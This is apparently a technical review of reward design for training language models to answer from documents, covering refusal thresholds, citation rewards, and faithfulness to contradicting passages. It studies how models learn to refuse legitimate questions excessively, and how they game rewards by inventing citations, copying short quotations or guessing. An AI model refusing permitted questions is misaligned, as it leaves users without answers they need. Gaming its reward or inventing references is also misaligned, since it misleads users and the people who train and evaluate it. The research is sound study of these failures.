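If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, refusals and wrong answers both earn 0 (r = w = 0), so the threshold is 0. A guess with any chance of being right then earns more on average than a refusal. Penalising wrong answers does not help if refusals get the same penalty, so the threshold is still 0 with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else.

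GRPO applies this rule within each group. A refusal has a positive advantage if its reward is higher than the average reward of the attempts in the group, which happens when the share of correct attempts is below the threshold. Only the position of r between w and c matters, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for correct answers, refusals and wrong answers are therefore equivalent to rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

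In Ground-GRPO, the model also has to judge whether the documents contain the answer. Let a be the probability that they do, and m the average score for correctness and citation when the model attempts an answerable question. An attempt then earns a(0.5 + m) and a well-worded refusal earns 1 − a, so attempting is better when

a > 1 / (1.5 + m)

If m is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Half of the questions in the second stage are answerable, so a model that could not tell which ones were would earn more reward by attempting them all as soon as m passed 0.5. Removing the citation penalty raises m, because a correct statement with a bad citation then earns 0.5 instead of 0. That lowers the threshold and favours attempting an answer over refusing, which fits what happened to the two Qwen3 models.

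### How ordinary training removes refusals

A reward with a threshold of 0 can make models refuse less often. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics with a reward for correct answers, then gave them problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary condition was missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one collection of these problems fell from 30% before training to 8% after. The other three models also refused much less often. The study used PPO, but whether guessing raises the expected reward does not depend on the algorithm.

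To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for refusing those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the new versions by deleting information from the originals or making it vaguer. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged that about 87% of the rewrites had worked, so training probably rewarded the wrong behaviour on some problems. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the collection rose from 8% to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems.

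The share of unanswerable problems affects how readily a model refuses. Suppose a share u of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. It should attempt a problem only if its chance of solving an answerable one exceeds u/(1 − u), which is 11% when u is 0.1, 43% when u is 0.3, and 100% when u is 0.5. A real model can identify some of the unanswerable problems, but it should still give up on more hard problems as u rises. In the experiment, raising the share from none to half lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 36% to 25%. But a model may barely learn to refuse if the share is too small. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly learned to do so when 10% of problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

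Refusals also spread to other subjects. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognise the limits of its knowledge. This interpretation may be too generous. All their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had started to refuse nearly every factual question would have got the same result.

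*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses GRPO on the same unanswerable problems, aiming for a model that refuses and then explains what is missing. The explanation tells someone asking about a document what to look for next.

### Three rewards instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer a reward of 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being correct is above (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 50%. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals, the mean reward is −0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of +2.12, each refusal +0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. If refusals also earned −1, they and the wrong answers would each have an advantage of −0.38.

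(Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as one that discourages refusal. That is not quite right, as this example shows. Refusals lose out only when more than half of the attempts are correct.)

They trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions with retrieved web pages, using GRPO and a language model as the judge of correctness. They then tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents:

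| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| +1 for correct, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1 for correct, 0 for refusal, −1 for wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated refusals. By comparison, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by about 8 points and the error rate by nearly 29 points. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-valued model refused 84.5% of the time, while the two-valued model was wrong on nearly all of them. Accuracy fell most on MuSiQue, where the three-valued model refused 69% of questions and got 15% right, compared with 26% for the two-valued model.

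Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing, which makes it possible to test the threshold. These are the results for Llama on CRAG:

| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the refusal reward from 0 to 0.5 turned a net 9.7% of the questions into refusals. About 63% of the answers lost this way had been correct, within the 50% to 75% range predicted from the thresholds. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the lost answers had been correct, below the predicted 25% to 50%. So at −0.5 the model was still answering questions where refusing would have earned it more reward on average, perhaps because it overestimated its chances of being correct. These percentages are rough because they come from net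 changes between single training runs.

Wei and colleagues prefer a neutral reward of 0 for refusals because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But that measure uses the same weights as the neutral reward, so it is almost certain to favour that setting. If each refusal counted for half a point, the model trained with a refusal reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a lawyer checking a contract would probably accept more refusals than someone settling a bet.

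*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model which threshold applies. The instructions state a confidence level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With these scores, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper proposes this scoring for tests rather than training, but the same scores would work as a reward.

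Other researchers tune the refusal reward instead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns search agents, sets the reward separately for each question. It estimates the model's chance p of answering correctly and starts from a refusal reward of 1 − p, so refusing earns more on harder questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering is the better choice when p is above 50%, as it is with a fixed refusal reward of 0.5, but the difference in expected reward between answering and refusing is twice as large. The method then lowers the refusal reward if the model refuses too often across a batch and raises it if the model refuses too rarely.

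All of these schemes need a reliable judge of correctness. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple matching rule, the model collapsed into refusing about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. The threshold may explain this. If the rule matches only a share s of the correct answers, because the others are worded differently, the model's apparent chance of success falls to ps, and an attempt is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.5/s. When s is below one half, refusing is better even if the model is certain. With an outcome-only reward of 1 or 0, missed answers slow learning but never make refusing the better choice.

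A three-valued reward makes a model more careful but does not necessarily ground its answers in evidence. TruthRL compares the answer with a reference, so a correct answer from memory also earns 1. Even without any documents, the method reduced Llama's share of wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%. Ground-GRPO, by contrast, rewards a refusal whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the model remembers it. *GRACE* (2026) also bases refusals on the evidence, and requires the model to identify the passages it relied on before answering. Developers must therefore know the key evidence for every training question, which is expensive outside datasets that already mark it.

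### Citations that exist

A model that answers from supplied documents can cite the wrong one, but a program can easily stop it from citing one that wasn't supplied. A model that cites from memory can invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) quotes earlier estimates that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented in academic queries. It also points out that a fake citation looks as well supported as a real one unless someone checks it, and that most training pipelines don't check. A reward based on how citations look may therefore encourage a model to invent them.

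Checking whether a reference exists is fairly easy, because scholarly databases list most published papers. For a Stanford student project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, turned this check into a reward for GRPO:

R = (N_valid − 2N_invalid)/N − 0.1 k/|S|

N is the number of references in the answer, N_valid the number that the program finds in the databases and N_invalid the number that it doesn't. The last term is a small penalty for uncited sentences, where k is the number of sentences without a citation and |S| is the total number of sentences. An answer with no references gets −1, which is meant to stop the model from avoiding the penalty for invalid references by citing nothing.

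Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of real ones rose by 71%. The model also attached fewer digital object identifiers, the codes that link to a specific paper. The checker can catch a made-up code because it often leads to a different paper. By the end of training, the invented share had risen again to 79.7%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters invented 68.5% of its references without this training, so using a larger model helped more than the training did.

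The floor of −1, given to answers with no references, is too high to discourage the model from leaving them out. If a share v of the references is real and every sentence has a citation, the reward is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2. This exceeds −1 only when more than a third of the references are real. On average, about 15% were real before training and 23% at the model's best, so it would have scored higher throughout by citing nothing. It still gave more than seven references per answer, perhaps because it so rarely left them out that GRPO had no such answers to reinforce. A floor of −2, the reward for an answer in which every reference is fake, would have removed the incentive to cite nothing.

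Goyal's reward depends on whether a cited paper exists, not on what it is about, so a real but useless reference can still earn it. This makes a famous paper that the model can reliably recall a safer choice than an obscure one that answers the question. For a test question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained one shifted towards better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

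In *ATTRICITE* (2026), the model sees a passage with a missing citation, searches a database of papers, and must choose one that it has retrieved. It can't invent a paper, so there is no need to reward it for citing one that exists. The reward is 1 for the paper that the original author cited and 0 for any other. This is a better proxy for support, although another paper may support the passage equally well and the author may have chosen badly.

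*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test for Chinese legal research reports, breaks the problem down further by checking whether the cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim. A report might cite a real judgment and summarise it correctly, but use it to support a broader rule than the court laid down. Goyal's reward would give that citation full marks. An entailment checker should reject it, as long as the checker compares the claim with the judgment itself rather than the report's summary.

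### Citations that support long answers

Rewards based on support become more complicated when the model has to find its own sources. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents on questions that require identifying several unnamed people or places, such as "Who designed the museum that a retired sea captain founded in the town that hosted the 1952 regatta?" Before training, a language model breaks each question into single statements, such as "the captain founded the museum". After the agent answers, a judge model counts a statement only if the answer names the people and places in it, the cited web pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. The last condition prevents the agent from being rewarded for facts about a different captain.

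The reward combines this count with correctness:

R = (1 − α)R_o + αR_oR_s

R_o is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. R_s is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share in the group, and α is 0.3. A correct answer gets a reward between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one gets 0 however good its citations are. This penalises a lucky guess less than Ground-GRPO does. Like a small bonus for support, it still reinforces the guess unless a large majority of the answers in the group are correct.

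The effect on evidence was nonetheless clear. Zhang and colleagues compared agents with 30 billion parameters on questions that all of them could solve, each with about ten statements to establish:

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Statements supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| The same, then GRPO for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
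| The same, then GRPO with the combined reward | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Training for correct answers alone made the agents support less of what the question required, because the reward gave no credit for that support. They stopped refusing for the same reason. The combined reward also led to more correct answers on all four of the researchers' tests. Under this reward, wrong answers earned nothing. When the researchers instead gave every answer credit for supported statements, a smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of very hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. The judge appears good enough for the purpose. It agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 statements, though these came from only ten of the agent's searches.

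Research reports rarely have one correct answer, so developers score them against a list of criteria called a rubric. The prompt in *DR Tulu* (2025) tells the model to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and to mark the exact words that each citation covers, which gives a checker something definite to test. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adopt a similar set of rewards:

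R = 0.5 R_rubric + 0.2 R_format + 0.2 R_cite + 0.1 R_search

R_cite measures how well the cited sources support each claim, and R_search encourages the model to search enough. To write the rubrics, a language model first divides a topic into smaller and smaller questions, keeping only those for which it finds documents. It then derives both the training question and the criteria from this material, so the model being trained never loses marks for omitting something the documents don't cover. Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics on 750 pairs of reports, each consisting of an original and a version with three to five facts altered. The original scored higher in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% under rubrics that a model wrote after seeing the question and some search results.

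They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with DR Tulu, which has the same size. These are the citation scores on a test of reports about scientific literature:

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, no further training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DeepRubric, before GRPO | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, after 140 steps of GRPO | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
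| DR Tulu, after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Citations improved during GRPO, but Zhu and colleagues did not train a version without the citation reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, DR Tulu's score on the test's rubric rose from 84.8 to 89.6, while both of its citation scores fell. This is a risk of using a weighted total, because when citations make up a fifth of the reward, gains elsewhere can outweigh worse citations.

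Rewarding only support can lead a model to give short, copied answers that leave out correct information, because a short quotation from the passages is almost always supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, with the share of answer sentences that the passages support as the reward. On ASQA, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, and the share of reference answers that the model's answers contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

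A simple equation explains the attraction. If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, and the support rates are s_c for copied sentences and s_a for those the model writes itself, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Copied sentences nearly always have a higher support rate than the model's own, so the reward rises with ρ even if the model's own sentences get no better. The usual defences caused other problems. A stronger KL penalty kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model refused 64.5% of the questions, and two thirds of its sentences, such as "The museum opened," contained so little information that the question alone supported them.

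A quotation is still grounded, and it may be the best answer when the source is a contract or a statute. The objection to rewarding one is that this doesn't teach the model to write reliable sentences of its own. Pham and colleagues therefore give credit to a sentence only if the passages support it, the model hasn't copied it, and it adds something to the question. They also compare each sentence with all the other sentences in the group, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. An unsupported sentence then gets a negative advantage even in an otherwise good answer, and a supported sentence can get a positive one even in a poor answer.

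They tried this on four models and five datasets. In the median case, the share of unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the resulting answers about as helpful as those of the untrained models, and more helpful than those from every other training method they compared.

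## How can a model be trained to follow a document that contradicts its memory?

Researchers train a model on documents that contradict its memory, so that it has to use the document to answer correctly. This training makes the model follow documents more often, including false ones.

### Why larger models do not reliably do better

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, for example that wood is magnetic. The instructions told the tested models to use only the passage. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 96.3% of the questions right without a passage. With the invented passage, it chose the option that the passage supported only 47.5% of the time, while people chose that option 95% of the time on a sample of the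 questions. The passages were evidently easy to understand, so GPT-4o's memory is the most likely cause of its failures.

Larger models remember more, so a document has more chances to contradict what they remember. When Si and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5 models, the score fell steadily with size, from 56.1% with 7 billion parameters to 45.2% with 72 billion. But on CNQ, a set of search-engine questions with altered passages, Llama 3 scored higher with 70 billion parameters (65.0%) than with 8 billion (45.2%). Ming and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family were better at noticing that a passage lacked the answer.

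*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models tend to accept coherent evidence that contradicts their memory but resist mixed evidence, especially about popular facts.

### Turning a database into 10,000 questions

CANOE, the training method of Si and colleagues, creates such conflicts automatically from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They collected 30,762 triples about the subjects of Wikipedia's most-visited pages, and GPT-4o turned some of them into questions with passages. The object of the triple serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to label anything.

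GPT-4o uses the triple (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan) to write a straightforward question about Super Mario's country of origin, along with a description of about 150 words that mentions Japan. For a counterfactual question, GPT-4o first replaces Japan with something similar, such as South Korea, and then writes a description based on the altered triple (Super Mario, country of origin, South Korea). The question stays the same, but the only correct answer is now "South Korea".

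| Kind of question | Number | How it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | One triple, with a passage that gives the answer |
| Multi-step | 2,000 | A chain of two to four triples, such as Super Mario's developer and that company's headquarters |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | The passages for up to three multi-step questions, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Any of the other kinds, with the answer replaced by a false one |

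CANOE's "inconsistent" questions have a slightly misleading name, because their passages come from different triples and mostly serve as distractions rather than contradict one another. In FaithEval's inconsistent questions, two documents give different answers and the model has to report the conflict. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so 89% of the time on average. CANOE doesn't train this skill, and it has no questions that the passage leaves unanswered.

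Following the passage is the right choice on all 10,000 questions, while memory helps only when it agrees with the passage. The model therefore gains nothing by considering whether the passage is plausible.

### The three rewards

Dual-GRPO, the version of GRPO in CANOE, makes the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and finally a short answer of a few words. The model does this seven times per question, and each response can earn three rewards of 1 or 0:

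R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format

The accuracy reward checks that the short answer exactly matches the reference. The format reward checks that the three parts have the right tags. The proxy reward is for the long answer, which exact match can't score. The program replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the same question again. If the model now gives the correct short answer, the long answer gets a reward of 1. The idea is that a long answer that misreports the passage will lead the model to the wrong conclusion.

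Plenty of unfaithful answers would pass this test. Suppose the model reads the false passage about Super Mario, which mentions no toy maker, and writes four responses in the right format:

| Long answer | Short answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario comes from South Korea. | South Korea | 3 | +0.90 |
| Super Mario comes from South Korea, where a toy maker invented him in 1962. | South Korea | 3 | +0.90 |
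| Super Mario comes from South Korea. | Japan | 2 | −0.30 |
| Super Mario comes from Japan. | Japan | 1 | −1.51 |

The toy maker error doesn't lower the proxy reward, which only tests whether the model can recover the answer from the long response. Bad reasoning can earn the reward for the same reason. For example, "Sega developed Super Mario, and its headquarters are in Kyoto" leads to the correct city through the wrong company. An entailment checker should catch both errors. Copying out the whole passage would also earn the reward, though Si and colleagues found that adding a length reward to discourage this made no significant difference to the results.

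The test is weaker still when the passage is true. "Super Mario is a famous video game character" doesn't name a country, but the model may well answer "Japan" from memory when the program queries it again. With the counterfactual passage, the answer from memory is wrong, so the right one has to come from the long answer. Much of the proxy reward's value therefore comes from the counterfactual half of the data.

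### What CANOE improved

The average score over eleven tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3 for Llama 3 8B and from 49.0 to 68.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o scored 58.8. This average combines exact-match scores with FaithEval's multiple-choice accuracy and the share of long answers that MiniCheck judged fully supported. It also rewards brevity. On FiQA, for example, which has true passages, Llama's exact-match score rose from 11.4 to 82.7, even though the untrained model's responses had contained the correct answer 59.3% of the time. FiQA accounts for about 9 points of Llama's 22.6-point gain.

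If any response that contains the reference answer counts as correct, the averages rise from 57.4 to 73.6 for Llama and from 60.2 to 72.4 for Qwen. The individual results on this looser measure are more informative:

| Test | Llama 3 8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, altered passages | 58.2 | 80.9 | 61.0 | 75.2 |
| CNQ, altered passages | 45.2 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 |
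| FaithEval, invented passages | 52.0 | 74.6 | 56.1 | 70.5 |
| FiQA, true passages | 59.3 | 84.9 | 68.4 | 83.5 |
| Four sets with retrieved passages | 44.8 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 50.2 |
| Long answers fully supported, three sets | 66.6 | 74.6 | 60.8 | 74.6 |

Si and colleagues borrowed ConFiQA's 41 relations and its way of choosing popular subjects, so their training questions closely resemble ConFiQA and it is not a very independent test. FaithEval and CNQ have different origins, so the gains there are better evidence that the models learned something general. The gains were smallest in the setting closest to ordinary use, where the model is given retrieved passages that are often noisy and may lack the answer.

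### Why plain GRPO taught the model to answer in fragments

Si and colleagues also trained Llama on the same questions with ordinary GRPO and a single answer per response. This model averaged 60.5 on the short-answer tasks, compared with 67.7 for full CANOE. GPT-4o rated its longer writing 23.5 for readability and coherence, compared with 79.7 for full CANOE and 64.3 for the untrained model. Asked to simplify a text about the first Pokémon games, the model replied "Pocket Monsters Red and Green", and its summary of an article about comedy clubs was "Comedy clubs".

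Si and colleagues describe this as copying spans from the passage, though the Pokémon reply isn't quite a copy, since the text has "Pokémon Red and Green". Such fragments also made the MiniCheck score meaningless, so Si and colleagues left it out for this model. Pham and colleagues saw a similar collapse into short quotations when they rewarded support. CANOE's model stopped writing sentences because it was rewarded for short correct answers, and nothing in that reward favoured full sentences.

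The comparison between plain GRPO and Dual-GRPO doesn't show whether the proxy reward prevents this, because the instructions, format and reward all changed at once. The plain GRPO prompt asked for a concise response, while the Dual-GRPO prompt asked for both a long and a short answer. Keeping both answers and dropping only the proxy reward would show how much the reward contributes.

Other experiments replaced one kind of training question with an easier kind. Using true passages instead of counterfactual ones lowered the short-answer average from 67.7 to 62.6, a slightly larger drop than from replacing the multi-step questions (63.7) or the inconsistent ones (64.4). The model trained without counterfactual passages still scored 26 points higher than the untrained one, so much of CANOE's benefit seems to come from practice at finding an answer and stating it briefly. However, the average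 combines tests with true and false passages, so the loss on the false ones could be larger.

### The objection that documents can be false

In May 2024 Google's search engine returned advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages. One page was a forum joke and the other was satire, but CANOE would reward a model for repeating either.

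Si and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave their trained models the FaithEval questions without any passage, and the models answered about as accurately as before. This shows that the training didn't erase what the models knew. But the objection is about what a model does when given a false passage. In that case, the trained Llama gave the false answer, which counts as correct on FaithEval, 74.6% of the time, up from 52.0%.

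Whether a model should follow a document that contradicts its memory depends on what the user wants. A novelist who asks about her own manuscript wants answers from the manuscript, even if they are false in the real world. Someone who asks a search engine whether a mushroom is edible wants the truth. A model could in principle learn to use the instructions to distinguish these requests, but CANOE's prompt always directs the model to the passage, so its training includes no contrasting instructions to learn from.

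### Rewarding the true answer instead

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses ConFiQA but rewards the true answer when the passage is false. For the altered passage about Super Mario, it would reward "Japan", whereas CANOE would reward "South Korea", so a model that was perfect by one standard would fail completely by the other.

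Ordinary GRPO struggles to teach a model to reject a false passage. If the model reads the passage and answers "South Korea" every time, every answer earns 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. Lin and colleagues therefore add answers that the model writes without the passage to the same group. Suppose it answers "Japan" twice without the passage and "South Korea" twice with it. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes "Japan" more likely when the passage is present, even though the model wrote it without the passage. If the answers from memory score lower, the method shrinks their negative advantages by up to a factor of 100, so that the model can still fall back on its memory.

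Half of the training passages were true and half were false. These are the shares of true answers from Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA's multi-step questions:

| Training | With a true passage | With a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| GRPO, rewarding the true answer | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 75.1% | 43.9% |

Without any passage, the untrained model got about 26% of the questions in the last column right. The method's 43.9% is therefore too high to come only from ignoring false passages and using what the model already knew. One reason may be that only one fact in each of these passages is false, so the rest can still help. The model also seems to have learned new facts in training, since its accuracy without a passage rose to 36.7%. In another comparison, it correctly answered 22.6% of the questions where the passage was false and the untrained model hadn't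 known the answer.

Lin and colleagues argue that their model learns to recognise unreliable passages, and not merely how common they are. Their evidence is that when only 1% of the training passages were false, the method still scored 17.3% on false passages, slightly above GRPO's 14.3%. Its score rose to 29.3% with 25% false passages in training and to 43.9% with 50%, so their frequency clearly mattered a great deal.

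Preferring memory is also risky. If a country moves its capital, a document that reports the change will contradict an older model's memory, just as a false one would. Lin and colleagues recognise this, and give answers based on the passage an extra advantage term so that the passage is favoured when both sources do well. But ConFiQA's false passages contain altered facts, so they don't test whether the model accepts a genuine update.

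### How often are the documents right?

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed preference can be best everywhere. If a share π of the documents is right, and a model scores S(1) with right documents and S(0) with wrong ones, its average score is

S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0)

This is a straight line, and the lines for different training methods can cross. On the multi-step figures above, Lin and colleagues' method beats GRPO until about 87% of the passages are true, and GRPO is better beyond that. For Llama 3.1 8B, the crossing point is about 76%. The share of true passages is probably above both figures for a company that answers questions from its own checked manuals, but may be well below them for a system that reads anonymous forum posts.

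Pham Van and Tran found that the size of the conflict between a document and Llama's memory didn't indicate which was right. They measured conflict by how far a passage changed the model's predictions. With wrong passages, the average change was 0.375 when the model knew the true answer and 0.367 when it didn't. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an estimate of whether the model can answer the question by itself. Under its fixed rule, the model should trust its memory when the estimate is above 0.7 and examine the document otherwise. In Pham Van and Tran's test, which scores the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, this method got 17.0 with Llama, while the same model with no special method got 27.5.

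Their own solution lets the user state how reliable the documents are. The language model itself stays unchanged. It writes down what it knows, and small trained components estimate the probability P that each candidate answer is right. If the answer comes from the document, the program then adjusts P:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit x is log(x/(1 − x)), π is the user's estimate of how often documents are right, and π₀ is the share that were right in the training data, 0.25. Suppose the program gives "South Korea" a probability of 0.4. If the user also sets π to 0.25, the probability stays at 0.4, and the program rejects the answer because it accepts only answers above 0.5. If the user sets π to 0.9, the probability rises to about 0.95 and the program accepts the answer.

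With a Qwen3.5 model, this method scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best of the other methods. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, where following them is already the best policy. The method also depends on the model having useful knowledge to weigh against the document. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, most of which the model got wrong from memory, the method scored 2.0, while simply reading the documents scored 11.4.

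### Judging the source

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies whether models consider the source of a claim, by attributing equally plausible but conflicting claims to sources such as newspapers, governments and social media. A model that weighs sources also has to notice when they aren't independent, because ten websites that repeat one forum joke provide no more evidence than the joke itself.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this into a reward. A trained judge model assesses the agent's whole search using a six-layer decision tree, which covers whether the sources are independent and how the answer handles disagreements between them. Training with only this reward, while holding the retrieved pages fixed, raised the average grade given by a separate judge from 2.83 to 4.19. This suggests that models can be trained to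 handle sources better, but the reward depends on a judgement that is much harder to check than an exact match.

Better tests would help distinguish good judgement from a general habit of believing or doubting documents. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the same question under four conditions: with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, with too little evidence, and with an explicit instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. The score would count both justified and unjustified changes of answer. CANOE trains for the instructed case and Lin and colleagues' method for the false update, so a model trained with either would probably do well on one part of this test and badly on another.

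## Why is a correct final answer too weak a signal in long documents?

CANOE's passages are about 150 words long, so the model hardly has to search for the answer. In a contract or novel of 60,000 tokens, it must first find the few paragraphs that matter. If it rarely finds them all, few of its answers will be correct, and a reward for the final answer will give it little information about where to look.

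*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) used GRPO to train a model on long documents, rewarding only the answer. The share of needed passages that the model picked out soon stopped rising, and its accuracy on the training questions stalled too. To address this, the paper introduces an evidence reward, which gives the model credit for picking the right passages even when its answer is wrong.

### Choosing passages, then answering

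One of their training questions asks why the Mehrikans, a people in J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, died out even though they had defeated a European fleet. The document has 64 numbered passages, and the full answer draws on four of them, which cover the cause of the war, the battle, the changing climate and the diseases that followed.

Chen and colleagues treat the response as two choices, first of a set of passages Z and then of an answer y:

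π(y, Z | X, Q) = π_gnd(Z | X, Q) · π_ans(y | X, Q, Z)

X is the document and Q is the question. A single model chooses both the passages and the answer, writing the passage numbers first.

They then assume that the average reward for the answer depends only on which of the needed passages the model has chosen:

E[r_ans | Z] = μ₀ + f(Z ∩ G)

G is the set of needed passages, and μ₀ is the model's average reward without any of them, for instance from guessing. The function f never decreases when the model adds another needed passage. It may rise a little with each one, or stay at zero until the set is complete. The assumption ignores the fact that irrelevant passages can mislead the model.

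Let z_j be 1 if the model chooses passage j and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_j be the probability that it does. The model's inclination to choose the passage is a score s_j, which training raises or lowers according to its effect on the expected reward. That effect is the covariance between the reward and the choice:

∂E[r_ans]/∂s_j = p_j(1 − p_j) · (E[r_ans | z_j = 1] − E[r_ans | z_j = 0])

The difference in brackets is how much better the model does with the passage than without it. If the model chooses each passage independently, this equals the average gain from adding passage j to whatever else it has chosen. There is no gain when the other passages that make j useful are missing. If δ_j is the largest possible gain, and P(E_j) is the probability that the model's other choices make j useful, then

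0 ≤ ∂E[r_ans]/∂s_j ≤ p_j(1 − p_j) · δ_j · P(E_j)

Suppose a question needs four passages, the model selects each independently with probability 0.2, and it gets a reward of 1 only if it selects all four. The model selects the other three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, so the learning signal for any one passage is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.00128. An evidence reward of 1 for each needed passage adds a signal of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is 125 times as large because the model gets credit for the passage whether or not it selects the others.

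GRPO compares the rewards of attempts within a group, so if only the final answer is rewarded, a group with no correct answers provides no training signal. The model finds all four passages in one attempt out of 625, so about 98.7% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. With the evidence reward, an attempt that found three passages would still score higher than one that found two.

The problem gets worse with each additional passage. If the answer needs six passages and the model finds each with probability 0.2, the other five are all present alongside any given one with probability 0.00032, which is why the conference abstract of *LongRLVR* refers to "exponentially vanishing gradients". The problem shrinks as the model improves. If the model found each of four passages with probability 0.8, the other three would all be present about half the time, and a reward for the answer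 alone would work well.

The bound is less general than Chen and colleagues present it, because it strictly holds only if the model chooses passages independently. If the model instead finds all four together 20% of the time and otherwise finds none, each passage still has a probability of 0.2, but the signal is 0.16, five times the bound's maximum of 0.032. Real reading probably falls between these two cases, since a passage about the cause of a war may lead the model to one about the battle. The evidence reward doesn't fully solve the problem either, because its signal also contains p_j(1 − p_j) and is therefore tiny for a passage that the model almost never chooses.

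### The evidence reward

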